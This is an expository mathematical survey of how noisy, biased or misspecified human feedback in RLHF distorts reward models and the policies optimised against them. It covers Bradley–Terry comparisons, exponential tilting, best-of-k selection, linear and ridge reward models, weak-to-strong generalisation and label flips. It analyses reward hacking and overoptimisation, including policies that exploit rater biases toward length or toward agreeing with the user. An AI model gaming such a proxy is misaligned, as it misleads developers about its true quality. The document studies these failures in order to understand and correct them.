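# Faulty feedback in solvable models of learning from human feedback

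## Learning from human feedback, and the ways its signal can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems produce. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer has to write a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that helps around the house. The survey traces RLHF to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed inferring the goal from qualitative feedback, such as a person's choices between pairs of behaviours. RLHF later became a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

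People's judgements contain mistakes. Some of these wash out in training and others grow, and simple mathematical models can show exactly which do what.

### From judgements to a trained model

Learning from human feedback usually starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from human-written examples. Given a prompt $x$, the model draws an answer $y$ from a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$, called its policy. The policy before any optimisation against feedback is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

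Raters then judge the answers, and may score a single answer, rank several, or choose between two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Comparisons are popular because choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

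A reward model turns these choices into a score for every answer. Developers often build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number. They also need an assumption that links scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Under it, the log-odds of preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ equal the difference of their rewards:

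$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, raters choose each half the time. They choose the better answer 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time when it is higher by 2. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, because adding 5 to every reward changes none of the probabilities. They also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the fit becomes a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes.

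Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher. The best-known algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each change to the policy small.

The true reward, $r^*$, is the quality the designer wants, and it usually can't be observed during training. The proxy reward, $r$, is the signal the algorithm optimises. In standard RLHF the proxy is the fitted reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also treats AI judges and automatic checkers as proxies. A checker may compare a final answer with a known solution or, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes, run a program against tests. Any of these proxies can differ from $r^*$.

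### Noise, bias and misspecification

Suppose a baker wants to know which cakes taste best and asks customers to score them out of ten. Taste is the true reward, and the average score is the proxy.

Scores vary with a customer's mood and hunger, which have nothing to do with the cake. This variation is random noise, meaning error that, given the true quality, does not depend on any property of the thing being judged. Averaging more customers' scores reduces this error. If single scores scatter around the right value with a standard deviation of two points, the average of 100 scores is typically off by 0.2 points, and the average of 10,000 by 0.02.

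Now suppose that customers add a point for thick icing, whatever the cake tastes like. This error is a systematic bias because it depends on a property of the cake. With 10,000 customers, the baker can estimate the iced cake's average score very precisely, but that average is still a point too high. A baker who aims for high scores will soon put thick icing on every cake. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) cites behavioural studies that found both bias and uncertainty in human ratings.

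Misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's assumed model of the feedback and the process that produced it, can do harm even when everyone reports their preferences honestly. Suppose 60% of a baker's customers slightly prefer an almond cake to a plain one, and the other 40% detest almonds. The baker analyses their choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that all customers share one scale of taste and treats minority choices as errors. The fitted reward is higher for the almond cake by $\log(60/40) \approx 0.41$. This implies that the almond cake is a little better for everyone, and the strong dislike of the 40% is lost.

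Bias and misspecification overlap. The icing bias misleads the baker because the baker's model of the customers leaves out icing. A baker who knew about the bias could correct for it by subtracting a point. The almonds are a harder problem because none of the individual answers is wrong, so correcting them cannot help.

Even a small bias in raters' choices can carry through to the learned reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which a fifth of all comparisons come from raters under strain, and strain raises their probability of choosing a certain style of answer by 0.15. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives that style an extra reward of about 0.12. Collecting more data does not remove this shift, though it would average out independent deviations with a mean of zero. If raters who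 share working conditions also tend to err together, the dataset holds less information than its size suggests, but the average shift is the same. Nobody has yet measured whether real raters shift in this way.

The harm from misspecification depends on its form. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied a learner that infers rewards from demonstrations using an imperfect model of the person who gives them. They proved that even a model extremely close to the truth can lead to a squared error in the inferred reward that is more than half the largest possible. Their construction is contrived, however, because it places the mismatch on exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a smoothness condition that excludes such cases (strong log-concavity in the reward parameters), they proved that the expected squared error in the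 reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

### Optimising against the proxy

A reward model is most trustworthy on answers like those it was trained on. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain, developers therefore penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

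$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The formula omits the prompt for brevity. Natural logarithms give the distance in nats. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gave half the time, its distance from the reference policy is 0.69 nats. If the reference policy gave that answer once in a thousand times, the distance is 6.9 nats.

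Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses $\beta$ this way, but many other papers, including that of Kwa and colleagues, use it for the inverse, the penalty coefficient.

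If the policy may be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution. Define a candidate

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \log Z\right]$$

Substitute this into the objective. The terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and what remains is

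$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)\right]$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi_\beta$ is the unique best policy. This reweighting of the reference policy by $e^{\beta r}$ is called exponential tilting.

Tilting multiplies the odds between two answers by $e$ raised to $\beta$ times their reward gap, whether that gap is deserved or mistaken. If a kind of answer makes up 1% of the reference policy's output and the proxy scores it one point above everything else, its share rises to 2.7% at $\beta = 1$ and to 60% at $\beta = 5$. At $\beta = 10$, the 0.12 that strained raters added to their favourite style multiplies its odds by 3.3.

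Real training only approximates this solution. Shapira and colleagues say PPO approximates it when training runs close to convergence and the network is flexible enough. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses the same formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, so it doesn't need a separate reward model.

The other common optimiser, best-of-k selection, involves no training. It draws $k$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger $k$ means more optimisation pressure. When no two answers tie, selection multiplies each answer's reference probability by $kU^{k-1}$, where $U$ is the share of reference answers that score no higher. With $k = 10$, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about nine times as likely, and the median answer becomes about fifty times less likely.

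Best-of-k therefore depends only on how the answers rank, while tilting depends on their actual scores. If an error raises the top answer's score from 3 to 30, tilting gives that answer far more probability, but best-of-k selects exactly as before. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) connects the two methods with a sampler that picks one of the draws at random, with odds that grow exponentially with the score, instead of always keeping the top answer. As the number of draws n grows, the sampler's distribution approaches exponential tilting, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

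Many papers state that best-of-k sampling gives a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log k - (k-1)/k$ nats, which is about 1.4 for ten draws and 3.6 for a hundred. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this is only an upper bound. If the reference policy has just two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, for any $k$. The formula is accurate when each answer is very improbable, which is usually true of long texts.

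More optimisation pressure raises the expected proxy reward under either optimiser. The true reward may also rise at first, then fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. This later stage is called overoptimisation, and researchers have observed it in experiments with reward models.

### Two meanings of generalisation

In most of machine learning, a model generalises well if its errors stay small on new inputs from the same source as its training data. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the word this way, defining generalisation error as the average squared distance between the system's output and the correct output on new inputs. Developers can run a similar test on a reward model with fresh comparisons. But the designer cares about the true reward of the optimised policy's answers, and optimisation has changed the distribution of those answers.

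The two measures can give very different results. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses toy cases like the following. Suppose 99% of the reference policy's answers have a true reward of 0, and the proxy scores them correctly. The other 1% have a true reward of −1, but the proxy scores them +1. The proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers is only 0.04. After tilting at $\beta = 5$, however, the bad answers make up 60% of the output, and the average true reward falls from −0.01 to −0.60. A high mean squared error can be just as misleading. A proxy that overrates every answer by 10 points has a mean squared error of 100 but still produces exactly the right policy, because the constant cancels in $Z$.

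### What makes a model solvable

A solvable model is a simplified learning problem whose outcome one can write as a formula or a small set of equations. Such models often use normal distributions. If the rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, tilting by those rewards raises their mean by $\beta\sigma^2$ and leaves their standard deviation unchanged. The KL divergence is $\beta^2\sigma^2/2$, so the gain equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, and doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that, in a model with independent, normally distributed true rewards, no policy can gain more than this from a given divergence.

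Other simplifications serve the same purpose. Halder and Pehlevan make both the correct output and the judge's target linear functions of the input, and let the number of input dimensions and the number of training examples grow together. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, sort answers into good and bad, which reduces training against an error-prone checker to one equation for the share of bad answers. Their checker errs at fixed rates, but real checkers may also err systematically. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any function. In this setting, called the population limit, sampling error is zero, so any remaining error must come from the feedback or from the learner's assumptions about it.

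Solvable models are less realistic than the systems they represent. Actual reward models are neural networks that learn their own features from a limited number of comparisons, and actual training stops short of the exact optimum. A solvable model can show that a fault turns improvement into decline past a certain threshold, and which quantities set that threshold, but it cannot give the threshold's value for a particular chatbot. Its conclusion may also depend on an assumption made for convenience. For example, Kwa and colleagues prove that optimisation can succeed when very large reward errors are rare enough, but their proof assumes that the error is independent of the true reward. They concede that this assumption seems not to hold in practice, but leave open the possibility that a weaker one might be enough.

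The table below lists the feedback fault and the optimiser in each of seven solvable models. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in the last row, is a training algorithm that rates each answer against others drawn for the same prompt.

| Case | Fault | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward model trained on ratings | Random noise, and systematic bias tied to features of the answer | Exponential tilting |
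| Comparisons that no single reward explains | Misspecification: raters differ in ways the data omit | Choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward |
| Raters who prefer agreement | Systematic bias towards answers that endorse the user's belief | Exponential tilting; best-of-k selection |
| Reward model accurate on its data only | Systematic error on answers that are rare under the reference policy | Exponential tilting |
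| Thin and heavy tails | Reward error independent of the true reward | KL-penalised optimisation; a cut-off on the proxy reward |
| Mistaken judge | Systematic error: the judge's target differs from the correct output | Best-of-k selection and a softened version of it |
| Checker that makes mistakes | Wrong answers that pass and right answers that fail | GRPO |

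## A linear reward model trained on noisy and biased ratings

The last step of a typical reward model is linear. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues report 768 features for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Developers usually train the whole network. If they instead hold the features fixed, fit only the final layer and ask raters for numerical scores, learning the reward becomes ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution.

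### The least-squares solution

Let $x$ now stand for the $d$ features of an answer, each with mean zero over the reference policy's answers, and let $y$ stand for the answer's rating. The true reward is $w^* \cdot x$, a weighted sum of the features. Raters report

$$y = w^* \cdot x + u \cdot x + \varepsilon$$

The last term is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The middle term is a systematic bias that is linear in the features. If the raters' only bias is toward long answers, only the length entry of $u$ is non-zero. An entry of 0.5 means an answer one standard deviation longer than average gets an extra half point, regardless of its quality.

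Stack $n$ ratings into a vector $\mathbf{y}$ and their features into a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows. Least squares picks the weights $\hat{w}$ that minimise $|\mathbf{y} - X\hat{w}|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $X^\top X \hat{w} = X^\top \mathbf{y}$, and substituting the formula for the ratings gives

$$\hat{w} = w^* + u + (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The noise averages out as $n$ grows, so $\hat{w}$ converges to $w^* + u$. More ratings cannot separate $w^*$ from $u$, because only their sum affects the ratings. To remove $u$, a designer would need outside information, such as a few answers with known true rewards.

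The excess error is the average squared gap between learned and true reward on new answers. It has a simple form when the features are isotropic Gaussian, meaning independent and normally distributed with variance one. The gap is then $|\hat{w} - w^*|^2$. The cross term between $u$ and the noise averages to zero, which leaves $|u|^2$ plus $\sigma^2$ times the expected trace of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. For Gaussian features that expected trace is $d/(n-d-1)$. If $d$ and $n$ are both large and $\alpha = d/n$ is below 1, the result is

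$$\text{excess error} = |u|^2 + \sigma^2 \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The noise term is a standard result. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) restates it for features that may be correlated and need not be Gaussian. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) derives a general formula for regression in which the training and test data have different underlying weights. With isotropic features and no regularisation, this formula reduces to the same sum.

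Take 100 features, a noise variance of 1 and $|u|^2 = 0.25$, which is the length bias of half a point.

| Ratings | Noise term | Bias term | Error against the true reward | Error against fresh ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.250 | 0.361 | 1.111 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 1.010 |

With more than five ratings per feature, bias contributes more to the error than noise does. Increasing the number of ratings from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the noise term by 90% but the total error by only 28%.

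The last column shows the error a developer would measure when testing the reward model on new ratings from the same raters. No predictor can get below 1.0, the variance of the noise, so with 10,000 ratings the model looks almost perfect. The test cannot detect the bias because the new ratings contain it too.

### Tastes and qualities outside the features

When a rater's bias is not a weighted sum of the features, least squares learns the bias's linear projection, which is the weighted sum closest to it on average. The remainder is uncorrelated with every feature, so it does not affect the weights in the population limit, but it acts as additional noise in a finite sample.

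Suppose raters give a flat bonus of half a point to any answer of above-average length, and length follows a standard normal distribution. Measured from its mean, the bonus is +0.25 for long answers and −0.25 for short ones. Its projection onto a linear function of length has a slope of $0.25\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.20 points per standard deviation. On typical answers, the linear model is less biased than the raters, with a mean squared bias of 0.040 instead of 0.063. But for an answer four standard deviations longer than average, it adds 0.80 points where the raters would add 0.25, and its bonus keeps growing for as long as the policy can lengthen its answers.

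A bias in the ratings can also have no effect on the learned weights. If raters mark down unusually short and unusually long answers equally, and length is distributed symmetrically around its mean, the projection is zero.

Missing features cause error even when raters are unbiased. Suppose the true reward is accuracy, and the features include the number of citations but not accuracy itself. Both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Unbiased raters score accuracy, and least squares puts a weight of 0.8 on citations. For answers like those in the data, this gives a squared error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, the lowest that any linear reward based on citations can reach. Hastie and colleagues call this remaining error misspecification bias. Adding features can reduce it, and they show that when this bias is large enough, the best regression may have more features than data points.

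If the correlation between citations and accuracy is zero, the error becomes $1 + 0.8^2 = 1.64$, which is worse than the error of 1 from giving every answer the same reward.

Exact exponential tilting would not by itself break the correlation between citations and accuracy. Tilting by citations multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same number of citations by a common factor, so the mix of accurate and inaccurate answers within each group does not change. The optimised policy cites more and is more accurate. The correlation can break when the prompts change, when developers reuse the reward model on answers from a different language model, or when the training algorithm departs from exact tilting, for instance because the policy learns an easy way to add citations.

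### What ridge regularisation does

Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda |w|^2$ to the average squared error, which pulls the weights towards zero. In the population limit with isotropic features, the solution is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{w^* + u}{1 + \lambda}$$

The penalty shrinks signal and bias by the same factor. Suppose $|w^*| = 1$ and the bias $u$ is at right angles to the true weights $w^*$, with $|u|^2 = 0.25$ as before. The best penalty is then $\lambda = 0.25$, which reduces the excess error from 0.25 to 0.20. This improvement comes only from rescaling the learned weights, so they still rank answers in the same order.

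A ridge penalty does reduce the effect of noise. In a finite sample, the features happen to vary little along some directions, and the noise in the learned weights is largest there. Ridge shrinks the weights most along those directions, so it brings the learned weights closer to the direction of $w^* + u$. Without bias, the best penalty is $\sigma^2\alpha/|w^*|^2$, or 0.1 for 1,000 ratings of 100 features.

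With fewer ratings than features, even unpenalised regression behaves as if it were regularised. Many sets of weights then fit the ratings perfectly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest norm. These weights capture, on average, a fraction $n/d$ of the squared length of both $w^*$ and $u$, which gives

$$\text{excess error} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)|w^*|^2 + \frac{|u|^2}{\alpha} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha - 1}$$

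With 50 ratings of 100 features, the bias term drops to 0.125, but the learner also loses half of the signal. The total is 1.625, which is worse than with a constant reward.

If features are uncorrelated, ridge regression multiplies the weight of a feature with variance $s$ by $s/(s+\lambda)$, so it shrinks the weights of low-variance features more. This can make a bias larger relative to the signal. Suppose quality has variance 1 and true weight 1, while length has variance 4 and a biased weight of 0.5. A penalty of $\lambda = 1$ reduces the weight on quality to 0.5 but the weight on length only to 0.4, which raises the ratio of the length weight to the quality weight from 0.5 to 0.8. If length varied less than quality, the penalty would lower this ratio.

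Shrinkage is also the wrong correction for raters who avoid the ends of the scale. If they halve every difference, so that $u = -w^*/2$, the learned weights are already too small before any shrinkage. In the population limit, a penalty of −0.5 would recover $w^*$ exactly. Patil and colleagues prove that when noise is low, a negative penalty can be best for this kind of mismatch even with more data points than features.

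### From learned weights to an optimised policy

Now tilt the reference policy by the learned reward, and suppose that the features of its answers are isotropic Gaussian. Tilting multiplies their density, which is proportional to $e^{-|x|^2/2}$, by $e^{\beta \hat{w}\cdot x}$. Completing the square in the exponent gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}|x|^2 + \beta \hat{w} \cdot x = -\tfrac{1}{2}|x - \beta\hat{w}|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2|\hat{w}|^2$$

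The features of the optimised policy's answers are therefore Gaussian with the same spread, and their mean has moved from zero to $\beta\hat{w}$. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means, $\beta^2|\hat{w}|^2/2$. The average true reward has risen by $w^* \cdot \beta\hat{w} = \beta|w^*||\hat{w}|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the learned and the true weights. Eliminating $\beta$ leaves

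$$\text{true gain} = |w^*| \cos\theta \, \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

The proxy gain is $|\hat{w}|\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Aouad and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed rewards, the gain in true reward is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward. Here $\sigma = |w^*|$, so a perfect reward model reaches this bound, and a faulty one reaches a fraction $\cos\theta$ of it.

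The result does not depend on the length of $\hat{w}$, so shrinking all the weights equally cannot improve the policy. A smaller $\hat{w}$ requires a larger $\beta$ to move the policy the same distance, but the resulting policy is the same.

With $|w^*| = 1$ and the orthogonal length bias of 0.5, $\cos\theta$ is about 0.857 after 1,000 ratings and 0.891 after 10,000. With unlimited ratings it approaches 0.894, an angle of 27 degrees. At 2 nats, the perfect reward model gains 2 points of true reward, while the models trained on 1,000, 10,000 and unlimited ratings gain 1.71, 1.78 and 1.79. Their proxy rewards rise by 2.33, 2.25 and 2.24. A squared error of 0.25 therefore reduces the possible gain by only about a tenth, and the policy can still gain the full 2 points if the KL divergence is 25% larger.

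If the features are correlated or have unequal variances, the same derivation works with $\cos\theta$ replaced by the correlation between the true and the learned reward over the reference policy's answers. The true gain from best-of-$k$ selection is $|w^*|\cos\theta$ times the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for ten draws.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies tilted policies with a linear reward but assumes that training uses the true reward. In its analysis, the shortfall comes from training on a finite set of prompts and from stopping gradient-based training after a finite number of steps. If the prompts cover the features well enough, the part due to the finite set of prompts shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of prompts.

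The gain formula has no turning point, so this model cannot produce overoptimisation in the usual sense, where the true reward rises and then falls. If $\theta$ is below 90 degrees, more optimisation always raises the true reward, though more slowly than with an accurate reward model. At exactly 90 degrees, the true reward stays level while the proxy climbs. Above 90 degrees, the true reward falls from the first step and keeps falling. A rise followed by a fall requires changing the model's assumptions, for example by allowing reward errors that are not Gaussian.

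A bias pushes the angle past 90 degrees only if it opposes the true weights strongly enough that $w^* \cdot u < -|w^*|^2$. A bias at right angles to the true weights can never meet this condition, however large it is. Suppose the designer wants accurate, brief answers, with true weights of 0.6 on accuracy and −0.8 on length. Raters judge accuracy correctly but add 1.5 points per standard deviation of length. The learned weights are then 0.6 for accuracy and 0.7 for length, and $\theta$ is about 103 degrees. At 2 nats, the proxy reward has risen by 1.84 and the true reward has fallen by 0.43. The answers' extra length lowers the true reward by 1.21, but their improved accuracy raises it by 0.78, so a developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that training had worked.

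### When a learner can beat its teacher

A learner can outperform its teacher, even though the results so far suggest that it inherits the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, and the resulting model outperformed GPT-2 on a variety of tasks. They named this weak-to-strong generalisation. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) explained it for regression with a short geometric argument.

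Write $d(f, g)$ for the average squared difference between two reward functions. Let $t$ be the teacher, $r^*$ the true reward, and $V$ the set of functions that the student can learn. The student $s$ is the member of $V$ closest to the teacher. The theorem states that

$$d(s, r^*) \le d(t, r^*) - d(s, t)$$

The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit $d(s,t)$, the part of the teacher's labels that the student fails to reproduce.

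If $V$ is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, a small step from $s$ towards $r^*$ stays inside $V$. The step cannot end closer to the teacher than $s$, which is already the closest point in $V$, so the angle at $s$ between the directions to $t$ and to $r^*$ is at least 90 degrees. The inequality follows because, in a triangle with such an angle, the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two.

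The theorem places no condition on the teacher, but it requires squared error, a convex $V$ that contains the true reward, and a student that finds the exact minimum with unlimited labels. The labeled inputs must also come from the same distribution used to measure the student's error. Training only a final linear layer gives a convex $V$. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to a broad family of losses that covers classification with cross-entropy.

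If the student can learn any weighted sum of the features, a rater bias of the form $u \cdot x$ lies inside $V$. The student reproduces this bias exactly, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. The flat bonus for long answers lies partly outside $V$, and the student discards the part it cannot express. Its error is therefore 0.040, which is the teacher's error of 0.063 minus the misfit of 0.023.

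Even this gain holds only for squared error on typical answers. When the true reward has standard deviation 1 and does not depend on length, tilting by the student's reward achieves a given increase in true reward with less KL divergence than tilting by the raters' expected scores, but only up to about 9 nats. Beyond that, the raters' scores are the better target because their length bonus is capped.

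Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that cannot represent the true reward exactly and are trained on finitely many labels. This version adds a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the lowest error the student's function class allows, and terms that fall with the fourth root of the number of labels. Leaving out the accuracy feature gives $\varepsilon = 0.36$, so the first term is of order 0.6 and could be larger than any guaranteed gain.

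In their experiments on 100 synthetic regression tasks, the student's gain almost equalled the misfit. They also trained students on a well-pretrained model of molecules, with labels from smaller, briefly pretrained ones. From eight such students on a dataset of molecular properties, they picked the one with the lowest teacher error minus misfit, and it had the lowest true error. But that error was 1.07, above the maximum of 0.90 under the exact inequality. All eight students exceeded their bounds, by 0.04 to 0.17, so the additional terms are not negligible.

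In another experiment, they gave the models little data for learning their features. The larger model (the student) then learned worse features than the smaller one (the teacher), and the misfit between them measured how much the student had lost. A large misfit is a good sign only if the student's features suit the task, and the misfit alone doesn't show whether they do.

More recent work gives exact errors for cases where the misfit comes from regularisation or scarce labels. Here the teacher is itself a regression fitted to noisy data. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student with the teacher's features, no penalty and at least as many labels as features copies the teacher exactly. With $m$ labels and $d$ features, where $m < d$, the student keeps only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in a random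 $m$-dimensional subspace. For isotropic features, a short calculation gives

$$\text{student error} = \frac{m}{d}\,(\text{teacher error}) + \left(1 - \frac{m}{d}\right)|w^*|^2$$

This is a weighted average of the teacher's error and the error of a constant reward. Zeinalpour and Najafi conclude that isotropic features allow no gain without a ridge penalty, but the formula does allow one if the teacher is so noisy that a constant reward would have a lower error.

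Unequal variances make a real gain possible, because the random subspace tends to keep high-variance directions, which may hold more of the signal and less of the teacher's error. Suppose the $i$-th feature has variance $i^{-a}$, the teacher had fewer ratings than features, and all the counts grow large in proportion. For $a$ between 1 and 2, the student beats the teacher at every $m$ below $d$. For $a$ between 2 and about 2.41, it does so only when $m/d$ exceeds a threshold. In both cases, adding labels until $m$ reaches $d$ removes the student's advantage.

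A ridge penalty on the student can also help. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, computed the errors when teacher and student both use ridge regression on isotropic features. If the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value, the student's error is never lower than the teacher's. If the teacher's penalty is below that value and the student has more labels than features, the student's error is lower for some range of small student penalties, because the student's penalty adds shrinkage that the teacher lacked. With unlimited labels, this shrinkage changes only the length of the weight vector, so the lower squared error does not improve the optimised policy.

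*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how fast the teacher's and student's errors fall as the teacher's data grow. The models use random non-linear features, and the results assume that feature variances and target coefficients follow power laws. A student can't improve on the rate of an optimally tuned teacher. But if noise dominates the teacher's error because of poor tuning, a suitable student always achieves a faster rate. In some cases the student reaches the best rate possible for any method, even though the teacher's error does not fall at all. The teacher's weights still contain the signal in these cases, and stronger regularisation recovers it.

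To beat a well-tuned teacher, the student needs information that the teacher lacks. Moniri and Hassani model this information as a direction learned in pretraining, along which the student's penalty is weaker. If that direction is close enough to $w^*$, the student can outperform an optimally regularised teacher.

None of these exact ridge results includes a rater bias such as $u$, but the same mechanism would apply to one. A student whose pretraining favours the direction of $w^*$ would shrink $u$ more than the signal, which would reduce the angle $\theta$. If the pretraining data reflect the raters' preference for length, the favoured direction is closer to $u$, and the student becomes more biased than its teacher.

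## Comparisons that no single reward can explain

Most RLHF systems learn from comparisons instead of ratings. A comparison records which of two answers a rater prefers but not how strongly, so the Bradley–Terry fit estimates strength from how consistently raters agree. The more evenly they split, the closer together it puts the two rewards. But raters can also split because some click the wrong button or because they want different things, even when the answers are not close in quality.

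### Labels that flip at random

Suppose raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, but an accident reverses each recorded choice with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the answers are. Let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ now stand for the logistic function. An answer whose true reward is higher by $\Delta$ then wins a share

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,(1-\sigma(\Delta)) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

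of its comparisons, and the learned margin is $\log(q/(1-q))$. With a true margin of 2 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the better answer wins 73% of the time instead of 88%, and the learned margin is about 0.99. Even a perfect answer cannot win more than 80% of the time, so no learned margin can exceed $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

The two answers keep their order as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Best-of-k selection depends only on order, so in the population limit it works as well as before. Exponential tilting weakens unevenly, because true margins of 0.5, 2 and 5 shrink to 0.30, 0.99 and 1.36. Doubling $\beta$ would roughly restore the effect of the 2-point margin, but the 5-point margin would still have only the effect of a 2.7-point margin.

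With three or more answers, even random flips produce comparisons that no single reward can explain. If the true rewards are 4, 2 and 0, each answer beats the next by a margin of 0.99 after flipping. A single reward would then require the top answer to beat the bottom one by 1.97, but the actual margin is 1.32. If all pairs are equally common, fitting a single reward gives a compromise in which adjacent answers are 0.79 apart.

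Flips that depend on the answer do more damage. Let raters err in one direction only: when they would have chosen the shorter answer, they choose the longer one with probability $\varepsilon$ instead. If the longer answer's true reward is higher by $\Delta$, which may be negative, its learned margin is

$$\log \frac{e^{\Delta} + \varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a longer answer gets 0.41 points more than a shorter one of equal quality, and it still scores higher unless its quality is lower by more than 0.51. This systematic bias also distorts best-of-k selection. Raters who favour answers that agree with them make the same kind of systematic error.

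### A loss that corrects for random flips

A developer who knows the rate of random flips can undo their effect on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a corrected loss for direct preference optimisation. Let $\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$ be the usual loss on a comparison whose recorded winner has a reward $m$ points above the loser's. The corrected loss is

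$$\tilde\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

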